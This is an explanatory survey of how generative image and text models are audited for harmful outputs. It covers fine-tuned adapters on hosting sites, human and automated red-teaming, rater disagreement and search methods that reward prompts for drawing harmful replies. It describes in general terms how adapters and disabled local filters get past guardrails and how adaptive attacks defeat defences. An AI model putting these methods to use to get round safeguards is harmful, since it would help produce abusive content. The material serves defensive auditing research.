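# Auditing generative image and text models for harmful outputs at scale

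## What an audit for harmful outputs involves, and why the number of models matters

An audit for harmful outputs is a structured test of whether a generative model produces or can produce a defined kind of harmful content, such as sexual imagery of children, gore, hate or dangerous instructions. A generative model is a program that writes text or makes images on request. Companies that build large models audit their own products in this way. Auditing is harder once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, because other people then adapt it and share their versions.

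On websites that host image models, such as Civitai or Hugging Face, a user can upload a file of a few dozen megabytes that changes what a well-known image model draws, along with a title, tags and a few sample pictures. The platform has to decide whether to distribute the file, but it doesn't have the pictures the user trained on, and the description may be incomplete or dishonest. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) treat this as a question of whether to intervene before the file spreads, and note that the answer depends partly on the platform's own rules. A site might accept uploads with a moderate leaning towards adult content but refuse any with the slightest leaning towards sexual content involving minors.

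### How the models produce output

A text model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the choice is random, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a dangerous answer on the next.

Diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, start from noise. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *What Lurks Within?*, give the standard account. In training, software takes a real picture $x_0$ and mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into it:

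$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar{\alpha}_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ grows, so the mixture contains less of the picture and more noise. A neural network receives the mixture and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) to make the squared error small. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove a little of it at each step. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that the network uses throughout this process. At each step, the software predicts the noise both with and without the prompt, then amplifies the difference by a factor that the user sets. A higher factor gives pictures that match the prompt more closely but vary less. An auditor who changes that factor, or the starting noise, can get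 a different picture from the same prompt.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen collection of examples, say the work of one illustrator. If every weight changes, the result is a file as large as the original. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids that. A network's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W$ frozen, trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and adds their product:

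$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix holds a million numbers, while at rank 16 $A$ and $B$ together hold 32,000. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open image model, Yuan and colleagues report about 25 MB for a rank-32 adapter and about 5 GB for the full model, two hundred times as much. The same arithmetic applies to text models. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, found a median file size of 160 MiB among public adapters for base models with 8 billion weights. A base model of that size takes up about 16 GB at two bytes per weight.

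An adapter works only when loaded with its base model. A user can load several adapters together, or permanently merge one into the base weights $W$, which produces a full-sized model with no separate adapter to examine. Suriyakumar and colleagues list combining and merging adapters among the ways a harmful capability can arise, but exclude both from the problem they study. This omission matters because platforms judge uploads one at a time, but users can combine them.

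### The audit loop

The common way to audit a model is through its outputs. Stripped down, the auditor goes through six steps:

1. Define the harm. Laws and customs differ between countries, so this is a choice. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, built their definition from the published rules of seven model-sharing sites and arrived at ten categories, which run from sexual content and violence to medical misinformation and spam.
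2. Choose prompts that might bring the harm out.
3. Sample outputs, preferably several for each prompt, because of the randomness in both kinds of model.
4. Label each output as harmful or harmless. A person can do this, or a classifier (a model trained to sort content into fixed categories), or a general model working from written criteria.
5. Estimate the harm rate, the share of test prompts that yield a harmful output. If 6 of 200 prompts do, the rate is 3%, for those prompts and that definition.
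6. Decide whether to release, restrict or refuse the model, or go back to step 2 with different prompts.

The evidence that comes out of this loop is lopsided. One harmful picture settles that a model can make such pictures. Two hundred harmless ones settle much less, since the auditor may simply have asked in the wrong words. Many adapters respond to a trigger, a word that the maker tied to the new subject during training, and Yuan and colleagues note that uploaders may omit the trigger from the description or disguise it. They see another weakness at the labelling step: classifiers that learned from natural photographs often do badly on synthetic pictures, and odd prompts push the pictures further from anything the classifier has seen. Searching for a prompt that works, and checking the results, often takes hundreds of rounds for a single model. (They were proposing a rival method, so they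 had reason to dwell on the faults of this one. The cost, at least, is simple arithmetic.)

The alternative is a non-generative audit, in which the auditor examines the model's weights or activations (the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input) without producing a finished picture or sentence. This leaves no outputs to label, and some versions remain possible where the law forbids generating the test output. However, a non-generative audit does not measure the harm rate. Suriyakumar and colleagues, for instance, predict whether someone trained an adapter directly on a harmful category of images, not how often a user would get a harmful picture from it.

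### Who audits, and with what access

An auditor's options depend first on whether they have the model's weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers usually lets outsiders send prompts and see the outputs through a text box or programming interface, but only the company can inspect the weights. If the model is open, anyone who can download it can both prompt it and inspect its weights.

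The original developer knows the most because it also has the training data. A hosting platform receives the weights with every upload but has to rely on the uploader for other information. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, say that platforms typically moderate adapters using model cards (the pages describing each model), tags, user reports and inspection of outputs. The descriptions lack detail. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran documentation software over 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each, and it found a declared training dataset for only 39% of them.

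Governments also audit models. Africa and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gathered their adapters by scraping a hosting platform, much as an academic group would. A regulator could demand more, such as training data or upload records, where the law gives it the power. Outside researchers can examine any open model they can download. Yuan and colleagues, for example, tested their method on 690 models from Civitai. Models specialised for the worst material are an exception. Suriyakumar and colleagues reached adapters specialised for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) only through authorised organisations, and never handled the underlying images.

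Companies that run adapted models on their own machines are also gatekeepers, because many people use the models through them without downloading anything. Wang and colleagues found two such companies offering 3,930 image models whose makers had advertised them for harmful purposes. These companies hold the weights and also see the prompts and outputs, so they could audit more thoroughly than a site that only distributes files. There is little sign that engineers have designed for such audits. Kliukovkin reviewed 62 research systems for running many variants of one base model at once, and none of them addressed whether to admit an untrusted adapter.

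An auditor of an open model has to test it without its safety filter, a separate program that blocks a prompt before it reaches the model or a picture before it reaches the user. Users cannot touch a filter that runs on a company's own servers. But when the model and filter are files on a user's own machine, Yuan and colleagues observe that the user can easily disable the filter and leave the model unrestricted. A clean result for the filtered system is therefore little evidence of how the downloaded model behaves without the filter.

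Developers can instead use concept unlearning, which changes the weights so that the model loses a concept. This is harder to undo. According to Suriyakumar and colleagues, Civitai uses a form of it to prevent CSAM in the image generator on its own website. They also cite several studies that found weaknesses in the technique, and Civitai's use of it doesn't affect adapters that people download and run elsewhere. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the rewards that Civitai users post for custom work, found that most of the requests were for LoRA adapters. It describes adapters as a way to get past a base model's guardrails through further training, where earlier users had to rely on clever prompts. Users can also share a successful adapter, so it can produce images for more people than one user's prompt does.

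### How many models there are

Hugging Face hosted 2,942,466 public models in the snapshot that Erfan and colleagues took in 2026. Users created 100,576 of them in 2022 and 1,145,805 in 2025. The total includes speech recognisers, text classifiers and many other models that nobody would audit for outputs such as gore, so it is an upper limit on the number of models on the site that might need such an audit. Only about 3% of the models had been downloaded more than 100 times.

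Narrower counts are still large. According to a 2026 Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, 151,448 models on the site derive from Qwen, an open family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 180 to 210 more arrived each day during the first seven months of the year. Some of these are only compressed copies. For text adapters, Kliukovkin counted 8,530 repositories on 24 November 2026 that their owners had tagged as adapters of seven popular base models. Kliukovkin also cites an earlier snapshot of 156,438 adapter repositories.

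Image adapters are harder to count. Suriyakumar and colleagues mention hundreds of thousands of new LoRA adapters trained on Civitai in a single month. The number comes from an undated customer story by RunPod, a cloud company that rents processors to Civitai, which quotes a Civitai engineer giving the figure as 868,069. The figure is a count of training runs and includes adapters that were never published, so a moderator would face fewer uploads, though how many fewer is unknown.

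Even so, the figure helps in estimating how much work an audit would take. If Civitai generated 100 test pictures for each of those adapters, it would produce about 87 million pictures a month, compared with the 50 million that RunPod gives as the site's entire monthly output. Reviewers who spent just one minute on each adapter, which is too little for a proper audit, would need about 14,500 hours a month, or roughly 90 people working full time.

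Nobody has a good estimate of what share of image model variants is harmful. Wang and colleagues come closest. They searched eight hosting and archive sites with 99 keywords taken from the sites' own rules, then had a multimodal model read the descriptions of the results. By 31 May 2026 they had found 23,947 models advertised for a purpose that at least one site prohibits or restricts. About three quarters offered sexual content or nudity. More than a third involved intellectual property infringement, which an auditor worried about abuse might set aside. The count treats each version and each copy on another site as a separate model, and it misses models whose makers avoided the keywords. It also can't be used to estimate a rate for image models in general, because the keyword search selects suspicious ones.

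Auditors could reduce the work by checking only the most popular models. In Kliukovkin's sample, the top 1% of text adapters received 30% of a month's downloads and the top 10% received 51%, so carefully auditing a tenth of the catalogue would cover half the downloads. In the earlier and larger snapshot, the top tenth accounted for 94.2%. The two samples differ in what they include and the period they cover, so it is unclear how much of the gap is real. Auditing by popularity seems sensible for gore or hate. It is much less reassuring for CSAM, because an adapter downloaded only a handful of times still does harm. Suriyakumar and colleagues report that offenders train adapters on particular children and share the small files among themselves.

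Waiting for complaints also works badly, because copies of a model often remain available after a platform removes it. Wang and colleagues found that sites had mirrored 40.76% of the harmful models in their collection, and that 11.99% were still available after a ban on the original platform. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined models that members of an online community shared for making fake nude images. Nearly all the explicitly sexual models circulated through a single archive, and 63.0% of the models on that archive had disappeared from their original platform at least once while people could still download them. A platform's decision covers every copy of a model only at upload, which is the case for auditing models before distribution despite the volume.

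The volume is more manageable because the variants descend from few base models. Africa and colleagues collected a sample of 63,288 image adapters, and two families, FLUX and SDXL, accounted for about 87% of those with a known base. An automated tool that must be prepared separately for each base model could therefore cover most uploads after a modest number of preparations.

### Measuring a detector's mistakes

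Any such tool will miss some harmful models and flag some harmless ones. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful items it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Suppose a tool gives nine uploaded adapters a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Four are harmful, with scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.35. Five are harmless, with scores of 0.75, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. If the platform flags everything above 0.5, it catches three of the four harmful adapters, a sensitivity of 75%, and flags one of the five harmless ones, a false positive rate of 20%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.33 would catch all four harmful adapters but double the false positive rate to 40%.

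Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on where the platform puts the cut-off. The usual one is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Four of the nine adapters are harmful and five are harmless, which makes 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless adapter. The two highest-scoring harmful adapters score above all five harmless ones, the third scores above four, and the last scores above three. The harmful adapter therefore has the higher score in 17 of the 20 pairs, and the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85.

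AUROC is useful for comparing tools but a poor guide to reviewers' workload. A tool with an excellent AUROC might have a false positive rate of 1%. If a platform received 868,069 adapters in a month and nearly all were harmless, the tool would send more than 8,000 harmless ones to human reviewers.

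## People who write the prompts and review the outputs

People can carry out every step of the audit loop by hand, and early audits of large text models worked this way. An organiser recruits and briefs testers, who write prompts. Software records each exchange, other people label the records, and someone settles the labellers' disagreements. The organiser's choices at each step affect what the audit finds.

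### Recruiting and briefing the testers

Some organisers hire crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online. Others hold public contests, work with universities or pay specialists, such as the 26 professional red-teamers used by Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. Experts from outside computer science seem to be rarer. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), researchers interviewed 22 people who red-team text models. None had worked with anyone from outside computer science on it, although the interviews turned up legal and cultural questions that made harm hard to judge.

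The briefing testers receive can also affect an audit's results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared the instructions in 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. Some listed categories of harm with criteria for each, while others did not define harm at all. To test the effect of wording, the researchers rewrote five real briefings for human testers into 45 versions, gave them to an attacking model, and collected 22,500 attacks on five target models. Attacks succeeded more often when the briefing included examples of harm, and less often when it defined the harm. They also succeeded more often with very general or very specific briefings than with those in between. Because the testers were software, the size of the effect on people is unknown. Still,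 if two audits used different briefings, a difference in their harm rates may come from the briefings rather than the models.

### A text audit by hand

One of those five briefings came from an audit at Anthropic, which *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) documents in unusual detail. The testers, 324 US crowdworkers, received instructions to make an AI assistant behave badly, along with a few suggested topics and a warning about sensitive content. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined.

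Each tester wrote a short plan and held a conversation with the assistant, usually of one to four turns. At every turn the software showed two possible replies, and the tester picked the more harmful one. This doubled the chance of catching a failure and gave Anthropic pairs of replies to train a scoring model on. At the end, testers rated their own success from 0 to 4. They produced 38,961 attacks, and by their own ratings about 35% succeeded.

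Self-ratings are a weak basis for an audit, since each tester may have a different idea of success. Ganguli and colleagues therefore ran a separate review task on 1,000 of the attacks, with three reviewers rating each transcript on the same scale. They measured agreement with a form of kappa, which corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of judgements that agree and $p_e$ is the share that would agree by chance. If two reviewers agree on 80% of items and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Kappa for the tester and the three reviewers was 0.32 on the five-point scale. When Ganguli and colleagues reduced the scale to success or failure, kappa rose to 0.49, and it was 0.55 for the reviewers alone. They call this poor to fair agreement.

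The audit covered twelve models: three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion weights), each in four versions.

- The plain version had no safety measure.
- The prompted version first read 14 example conversations with a well-behaved assistant.
- The rejection sampling version wrote 16 replies and showed the tester only the two that the scoring model rated least harmful.
- The last version went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which here meant training the model to earn good marks from the scoring model.

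Testers had the least success against rejection sampling, though the researchers note that it tended to avoid harm by being evasive. The example conversations made little difference. On the automatic harmlessness score, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three versions showed no trend. This result is less certain than it looks, because the RLHF models were trained to score well on the same scoring model that measured the improvement. The testers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version.

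### Harmless words, harmful pictures

A filter can often block a prompt that openly asks for gore, but a prompt that looks innocent and still yields a harmful picture is much harder to block. Ordinary users may stumble on such prompts. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes an open contest to collect them, which was advertised on social media and through six college hackathons.

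A participant typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures from five models, in random order and without the models' names. A participant who found a harmful picture submitted it with four notes: how the prompt worked, a rewording that described the picture openly, the type of harm, and any group that the picture targeted. Five professional safety raters then checked each submission. Participants earned points for every rater who judged the prompt safe and the picture unsafe, and the organisers multiplied the total by a score for variety, so that repeating one trick earned fewer points.

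Between July and October 2023, 214 people tried at least one prompt and 88 of them submitted something, for a total of 1,518 prompt-picture pairs. Many of the submissions were not quite what the organisers wanted. By the counts that Quaye and colleagues give, the raters judged the prompt safe and the picture harmful in only about 31% of pairs. In another 40% they considered both unsafe. (They rated the two in one task, so a disturbing picture may have made its prompt look worse.)

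The researchers also ran a set of proprietary classifiers over the pairs. The image classifiers missed unsafe pictures that made up 9.9% of all the pictures, or about 14% of those the raters judged unsafe. The text classifiers did far worse, missing unsafe prompts that made up 32.8% of all the prompts, or about 69% of those the raters judged unsafe. The classifiers date from 2023 and the pictures came from people hunting for failures, so the figures are a poor guide to how many everyday harmful pictures a current filter would miss. They still support using people to look for the cases that filters handle worst.

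### What people notice

An auditor who ran the prompts from *Adversarial Nibbler* against every new model would test only for harms that somebody has already thought of. Participants in the contest said they had used no particular method of attack for half of the submissions. When the researchers read the participants' free-text notes, they found two kinds of method missing from their own form, one based on wordplay and the other on gaps in the models' knowledge of religion, culture and history.

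Recognizing some harmful outputs takes knowledge that a general tester may lack. For example, a picture of a person eating a meal is harmless on its own, but if the prompt names a faith that forbids that food, a believer may find it insulting. The reviewer has to read the picture and the prompt together and know the faith's food rules.

To find this sort of knowledge, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (*Going PLACES*, 2026) repeated the contest's task with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India, mostly avoiding the largest cities. Staff at each university supervised the students who wrote the prompts. Before starting, the students attended workshops on AI harms and discussed which local symbols and metaphors a model might get wrong. Supervisors then gave feedback daily, and the researchers reviewed new prompts weekly. They collected 26,139 pairs from 524 people, compared with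 3,025 pairs in the contest data they used as a baseline.

Existing safety categories did not cover some of the harms, such as breaches of religious norms, disregard for local customs and ominous symbols. In Nigeria, for example, participants flagged a picture of a cat's eye because of an association between cats and witchcraft. The prompts were also more varied in language and culture than the contest's. Part of that variety must come from the briefing, because the researchers encouraged students to draw on their surroundings and everyday speech.

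Text models have similar weaknesses. Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), in *DisaBench*, drew up twelve categories of disability-related harm after workshops with more than 100 disabled people. Many of these harms can occur without a hostile prompt. Asked how a blind person can cook an egg, one model advised touching the hot pan. Reviewers agreed that the answers to 13.9% of the non-hostile questions in the test set were harmful. A filter for insults or threats would miss nearly all of these answers because their wording is polite.

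### When reviewers disagree

The knowledge that makes people useful as testers also makes them disagree as reviewers. In *Adversarial Nibbler*, the gap between participants and professional raters depended heavily on the type of harm:

| Type of harm | Pictures submitted by participants | Confirmed by at least 1 of 5 raters | Confirmed by at least 3 of 5 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 |
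| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |

The columns don't count exactly the same pictures, since a rater could choose a different category from the participant. Even so, a majority vote would have kept nearly all the sexual pictures and thrown out almost every report of bias. Quaye and colleagues suspect that personal background explains the difference, and say their raters were probably much less diverse than the participants.

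In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) examined how raters' backgrounds affect their scores. They showed 1,000 pairs from the contest, favouring those that had already divided raters, to 637 people spread evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. Overall agreement was only 0.24 on a scale similar to kappa, partly because of this selection. A random woman's score tended to be higher than a random man's, with a probability of 0.55. The probability that a Black rater's score was higher than a White rater's was 0.57. Between the youngest and oldest age groups, the probability was 0.503, very close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

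These differences are modest on average, but they can decide individual cases. The researchers simulated panels of five reviewers for the 450 pairs that involved bias. Panels of South Asian, of Latinx and of Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 pairs that panels of everyone else would probably pass. Yet a demographically balanced panel would still disagree a great deal. Most groups agreed among themselves only about as well as with outsiders. The clearest exception was Black raters aged 18 to 27, who agreed with one another about 1.4 times as much as with everyone else.

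Different groups of raters can score the same picture very differently. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), one picture came from a prompt that asked only for a person with schizophrenia. Raters from three groups of younger Latinx and South Asian men called it mostly not harmful, while raters from six other groups called it completely harmful. The type of harm matters for written prompts too. In *PluriHarms* (2026), ethnicity, sexual orientation and political affiliation each affected ratings of prompts about harm to children in particular, and age affected ratings of those about psychological harm in particular.

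Shared experience doesn't guarantee agreement either. All the reviewers in *DisaBench* had first-hand experience of disability, and two of them judged each of 525 answers. They disagreed on 143 answers (27.2%), and their average kappa was 0.31. Agreement was lowest for pity (0.09) and for erasure, meaning answers that ignore a disability where it matters (0.18). It was highest for physical harm and stereotyping.

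An auditor has to decide how to count answers on which reviewers disagree, and this choice can change the harm rate more than the choice of model does. In Kim and colleagues' study, the rate was 17.5% among answers on which both reviewers agreed. A fifth person, who had red-teaming experience, then judged 57 of the disputed answers harmful, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%. The overall rate would have been about 13% if every disputed answer had been counted as harmless, and 40% if every one had been counted as harmful.

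*STAR* (2024) describes a more careful process for harms that concern a particular group. Two reviewers label each exchange, and an arbitrator steps in when they disagree. Reviewers and arbitrators are chosen because they have expertise in the topic or belong to the group. This gives weight to the people best placed to recognise the harm, but an auditor still has to decide which group's judgement counts when a picture affects several.

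### Tools for human auditors

Better software can help people search for harmful outputs more effectively. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a website where ordinary users audit an image model. The site shows the pictures from two prompts side by side, keeps a history of earlier prompts, offers worked examples and displays which topics other users have covered. Users fill in a report form describing what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a better output would look like. They can then discuss one another's reports.

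In one study, 45 university students audited Stable Diffusion. The study lasted three weeks, but the individual auditing took only 40 minutes, after which students could continue on the discussion forum. They wrote 164 reports and tried about five sets of prompts for each one. Students compared prompts in 74% of the reports. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures of Pakistani people until they appeared beside pictures of Indian people, which were visibly better. A reviewer could not have found that problem by looking at any single picture.

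To check the reports, the researchers recruited 84 crowdworkers. On average, about 80% of them could understand why a report's writer saw harm. But in a few cases, most crowdworkers could not see a harm that every member of the research team understood. Deng and colleagues suspect that the people who wrote those reports belonged to groups with few members among the crowdworkers. Ten industry practitioners found the reports useful, and several wanted the side-by-side view for their own work. The study had no comparison group with a plain interface, so it cannot establish how many more harms the tool helped people find.

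*Vipera* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) included a comparison. It presents a tool for auditors who must make sense of many pictures at once. A vision-language model lists the things in a small sample of the pictures and arranges them as a tree, for instance a doctor in the foreground and an office behind. The auditor can attach a question to any item, such as the doctor's gender, and the software then labels all the relevant pictures and charts the answers. It also suggests further questions and prompts, so an auditor who has looked at doctors might try nurses next and compare the two charts.

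Twenty-four people, four of them experts, used three versions of the tool for 15 minutes each. All started with a basic version and finished with the full one. In between, they used a version with either the tree or the suggestions, but not both, and half the people were given each. People tried more prompts, asked more questions and rated their own performance higher with the full version than with the basic one. The suggestions on their own reduced mental effort.

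But people saved less evidence with the full version, bookmarking an average of 0.8 pictures or charts per prompt, compared with 1.2 with the basic version. Huang and colleagues think that people spent the time exploring instead. Another explanation is that everyone used the full version last, after they had already made the easy discoveries. The researchers did not count confirmed harms, and many of the participants' comments were about picture quality, so it is unclear whether the tool would help an auditor find more abuse or gore.

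More worryingly, auditors may not correct wrong automatic labels even when they can. Many participants noticed the mistakes, but only about half tried to correct them, and many ended up trusting wrong results.

### Coverage, repetition and throughput

Even a large group of testers can cover the possible harms unevenly. At Anthropic, about 50 of the 324 testers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some reused a single template to get through paid tasks faster. One participant supplied about 37% of the submissions to *Adversarial Nibbler*. The contest's organisers estimated that more than 70% of participants were in North America or Europe and almost none were in Africa. In the *WeAudit* study, race and gender made up 69% of the tags for affected groups, even though the website pointed users towards neglected topics.

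Gaps in testing can be hard to spot from the collected data alone. The Anthropic testers never tried to obtain harmful computer code, although the models had trained on code. Staff who tested the models informally found a class of successful attacks that was missing from the 38,961 collected attacks. Some testers asked for dangerous technical instructions, and the researchers could not tell whether those testers knew enough about chemistry or weapons to judge the answers.

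Manual audits are also hard to repeat, because new testers bring new ideas and the model may have changed in the meantime. Quaye and colleagues warn against using their data to rank models, partly because companies could change their models or filters during the contest. Ford and colleagues avoided some of these problems by sending the same 726 prompts, written by their red-teamers, to four models and later to those models' successors. The newer GPT and Claude models produced harmful answers more often than the older ones, a change that a new set of prompts might have hidden. However, the prompts covered only three categories of harm and only US English.

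The audit by Ford and colleagues also took a lot of labour. They collected 82,256 ratings for eight models, or about 10,000 per model. Other manual audits cover similarly few models. Ganguli and colleagues tested twelve, Quaye and colleagues five, Kim and colleagues three, and the *WeAudit* and *Vipera* studies one each. The six audits cover 30 models in total. Users upload 30 new derivatives of Qwen alone in about four hours, based on the rate in the 2026 Hugging Face report.

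## Generating test prompts automatically

Software can write test prompts far faster than people can, and auditors use it in two ways. They can prepare a fixed set of prompts and send it to every model, so that a difference in harm rates comes from the models and not from the prompts. Or they can search for prompts that produce harmful outputs from one particular model, using software that adjusts its prompts based on the model's earlier outputs. A search usually finds more failures, but the prompts differ for each model, so the results are hard to compare.

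### A fixed prompt set

*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a fixed test set for image models. It covers pictures that are harmful because of what people can do with them, such as forged records, fake app screens and diagrams that make a dangerous procedure easier to follow. These pictures may contain no gore or nudity.

Language models did most of the writing. One model chose pairings of a harmful use (from five) and a subject area (from ten) that the set still lacked, another invented a situation, and another turned it into a prompt. A reviewing model discarded duplicates and sent weak drafts back for up to three revisions. Five people then judged each remaining prompt, and the researchers kept those that at least four approved. Of 750 candidates, 669 were kept.

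The researchers sent all 669 prompts to 11 image generators, which refused an average of 2.45% of them. GPT Image 2 refused the most (36 prompts) and Wan 2.7 Image the fewest (3). Three model judges then scored each picture from 1 to 5 for how fully it fulfilled the harmful request. The score was above 4 for 94.6% of the pictures from GPT Image 2, but for only 16.6% of those from Wan 2.7 Image. The model that refused most often thus made the most usable harmful pictures when it complied. Across the 11 models, harm scores correlated strongly with how faithfully a model followed its prompts (a rank correlation of 0.96). A model may therefore score low for harm on a fixed set of prompts because it follows them poorly rather than because it is safe.

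Zhu and colleagues chose their prompts to cover many kinds of harm, not to match what users ask for, so the results don't predict how often harmful pictures appear in practice. To limit misuse, they plan to give the sensitive prompts only to approved researchers. This may also keep the set useful for longer, because a developer who has the prompts could train a model to refuse those and little else.

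Fixed prompt sets help auditors compare the many variants of a model. An auditor can run the same prompts on a base model with and without an adapter, and any large difference in the outputs comes from the adapter. But a fixed set is unlikely to include an adapter's trigger word if the uploader has hidden it.

### The same prompts every week

A hosted service can change without notice, leaving an old audit out of date. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) measured how quickly this can happen. They used GPT-4o to turn 200 news headlines about eight US politicians into requests for photographs, and added a reworded version of each request. They sent these 400 prompts to three image platforms every week for 18 weeks, from August to November 2024.

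Over the whole period, OpenAI blocked 17% of the requests and Stability AI blocked 15%, but their weekly rates were very different. OpenAI's rate mostly stayed between 15% and 20%. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October, when its rate jumped to about 64% within a week, 85 times the previous week's figure. The researchers found no clear change in its published policy. The higher rate lasted until two weeks after the election. Two audits of Stability AI run a week apart in October would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about how strict it was.

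The number of blocked prompts can also stay steady while the prompts being blocked change. Only three prompts were blocked in all 18 weeks, one by OpenAI and two by Stability AI. Small changes in wording also affected what OpenAI blocked. When it blocked one version of a request, it blocked the reworded version only 25% of the time, compared with 96% for Stability AI.

Greene and colleagues measured whether the platforms blocked prompts but did not assess whether the resulting pictures were harmful. This distinction matters most for OpenAI, which rewrote the prompts it accepted and removed the politicians' names from nearly all of them. StarryAI, the third platform, ran a fine-tuned version of an open model and blocked no prompts.

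An audit of a downloaded model stays valid for longer, because the weights don't change. The auditor must repeat it when the uploader replaces the file. The auditor may also need new prompts as users' requests change. Greene and colleagues suggest regularly replacing old headlines with new ones.

### How a search works

A fixed set of prompts can make a model look much safer than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences for text models, most of which had near-zero failure rates in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

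A search automates the middle steps of the audit loop. A generator writes prompts, the target model responds to them, and a judge (a classifier or a general model) scores each response for harm. The generator then uses the scores to write the next prompts. The auditor may add the highest-scoring prompts so far to the generator's input, or train the generator to write more like them. This repeats until the budget runs out or new rounds stop finding harmful outputs.

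For text models, this approach goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used a one-line instruction to have a language model generate half a million questions, so nobody had to write them by hand. They put these questions to a chatbot with 280 billion weights, and a classifier labelled 18,444 of its replies (3.7%) offensive.

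They then used these failures to improve the generator. In the most effective version, they trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. The share of offensive replies rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the same word because the generator had converged on one line of questioning that worked.

### Why a search repeats itself

A search that rewards only harm has no reason to look for a second kind of failure. The usual remedy is to reward variety as well:

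$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi,\; y\sim M(x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \lambda D(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the generator, represented by its probability of writing each prompt $x$. The target model $M$ produces an output $y$ for each prompt, and $r(x,y)$ is the judge's harm score. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and outputs. $D(\pi)$ measures how varied the prompts are, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much variety counts.

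Suppose the generator has found two prompts that expose different failures. Prompt A produces harm 90% of the time and prompt B 80%. The average harm score is 0.85 if the generator uses them equally and 0.90 if it uses only A. Without the second term, the search therefore drops B, even though an auditor would want to know about both failures.

Let $D$ be the entropy of the generator's choices in bits, which is 1 for an even split between two prompts and 0 for a single prompt. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the even split scores 0.85 + 0.1 = 0.95, which is higher than the score for A alone. But too large a weight favors variety too much. Suppose a third prompt, C, produces harm 5% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, an even split among all three prompts scores about 2.17, compared with 1.85 for A and B. The search would then use a third of its tests on a prompt that almost never works.

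Perez and colleagues used a different second term, which penalized the generator for moving too far from its original behavior. The heavy repetition appeared under the weakest penalty they tried, while the strongest produced questions about as varied and effective as a set written by paid human adversaries.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found the same narrowing with current training methods. Tava trained a generator against a text model that was itself learning to refuse, and rewarded the generator only for success. Variety was measured as the average distance between the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) of eight prompts written for the same harmful request. In three runs, this distance fell to between 0.61 and 0.63 of its starting value, while success on the first attempt rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. The loss of variety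 wasn't immediate, and in two runs the prompts became more varied before they narrowed, so an auditor who checked only at the start would have missed it.

Tava's training included a penalty like Perez and colleagues', but with a very small weight. Other methods reward variety directly. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a system in which a general model first lists many goals for the search, and a separate generator is then rewarded for attempts that differ from its past ones.

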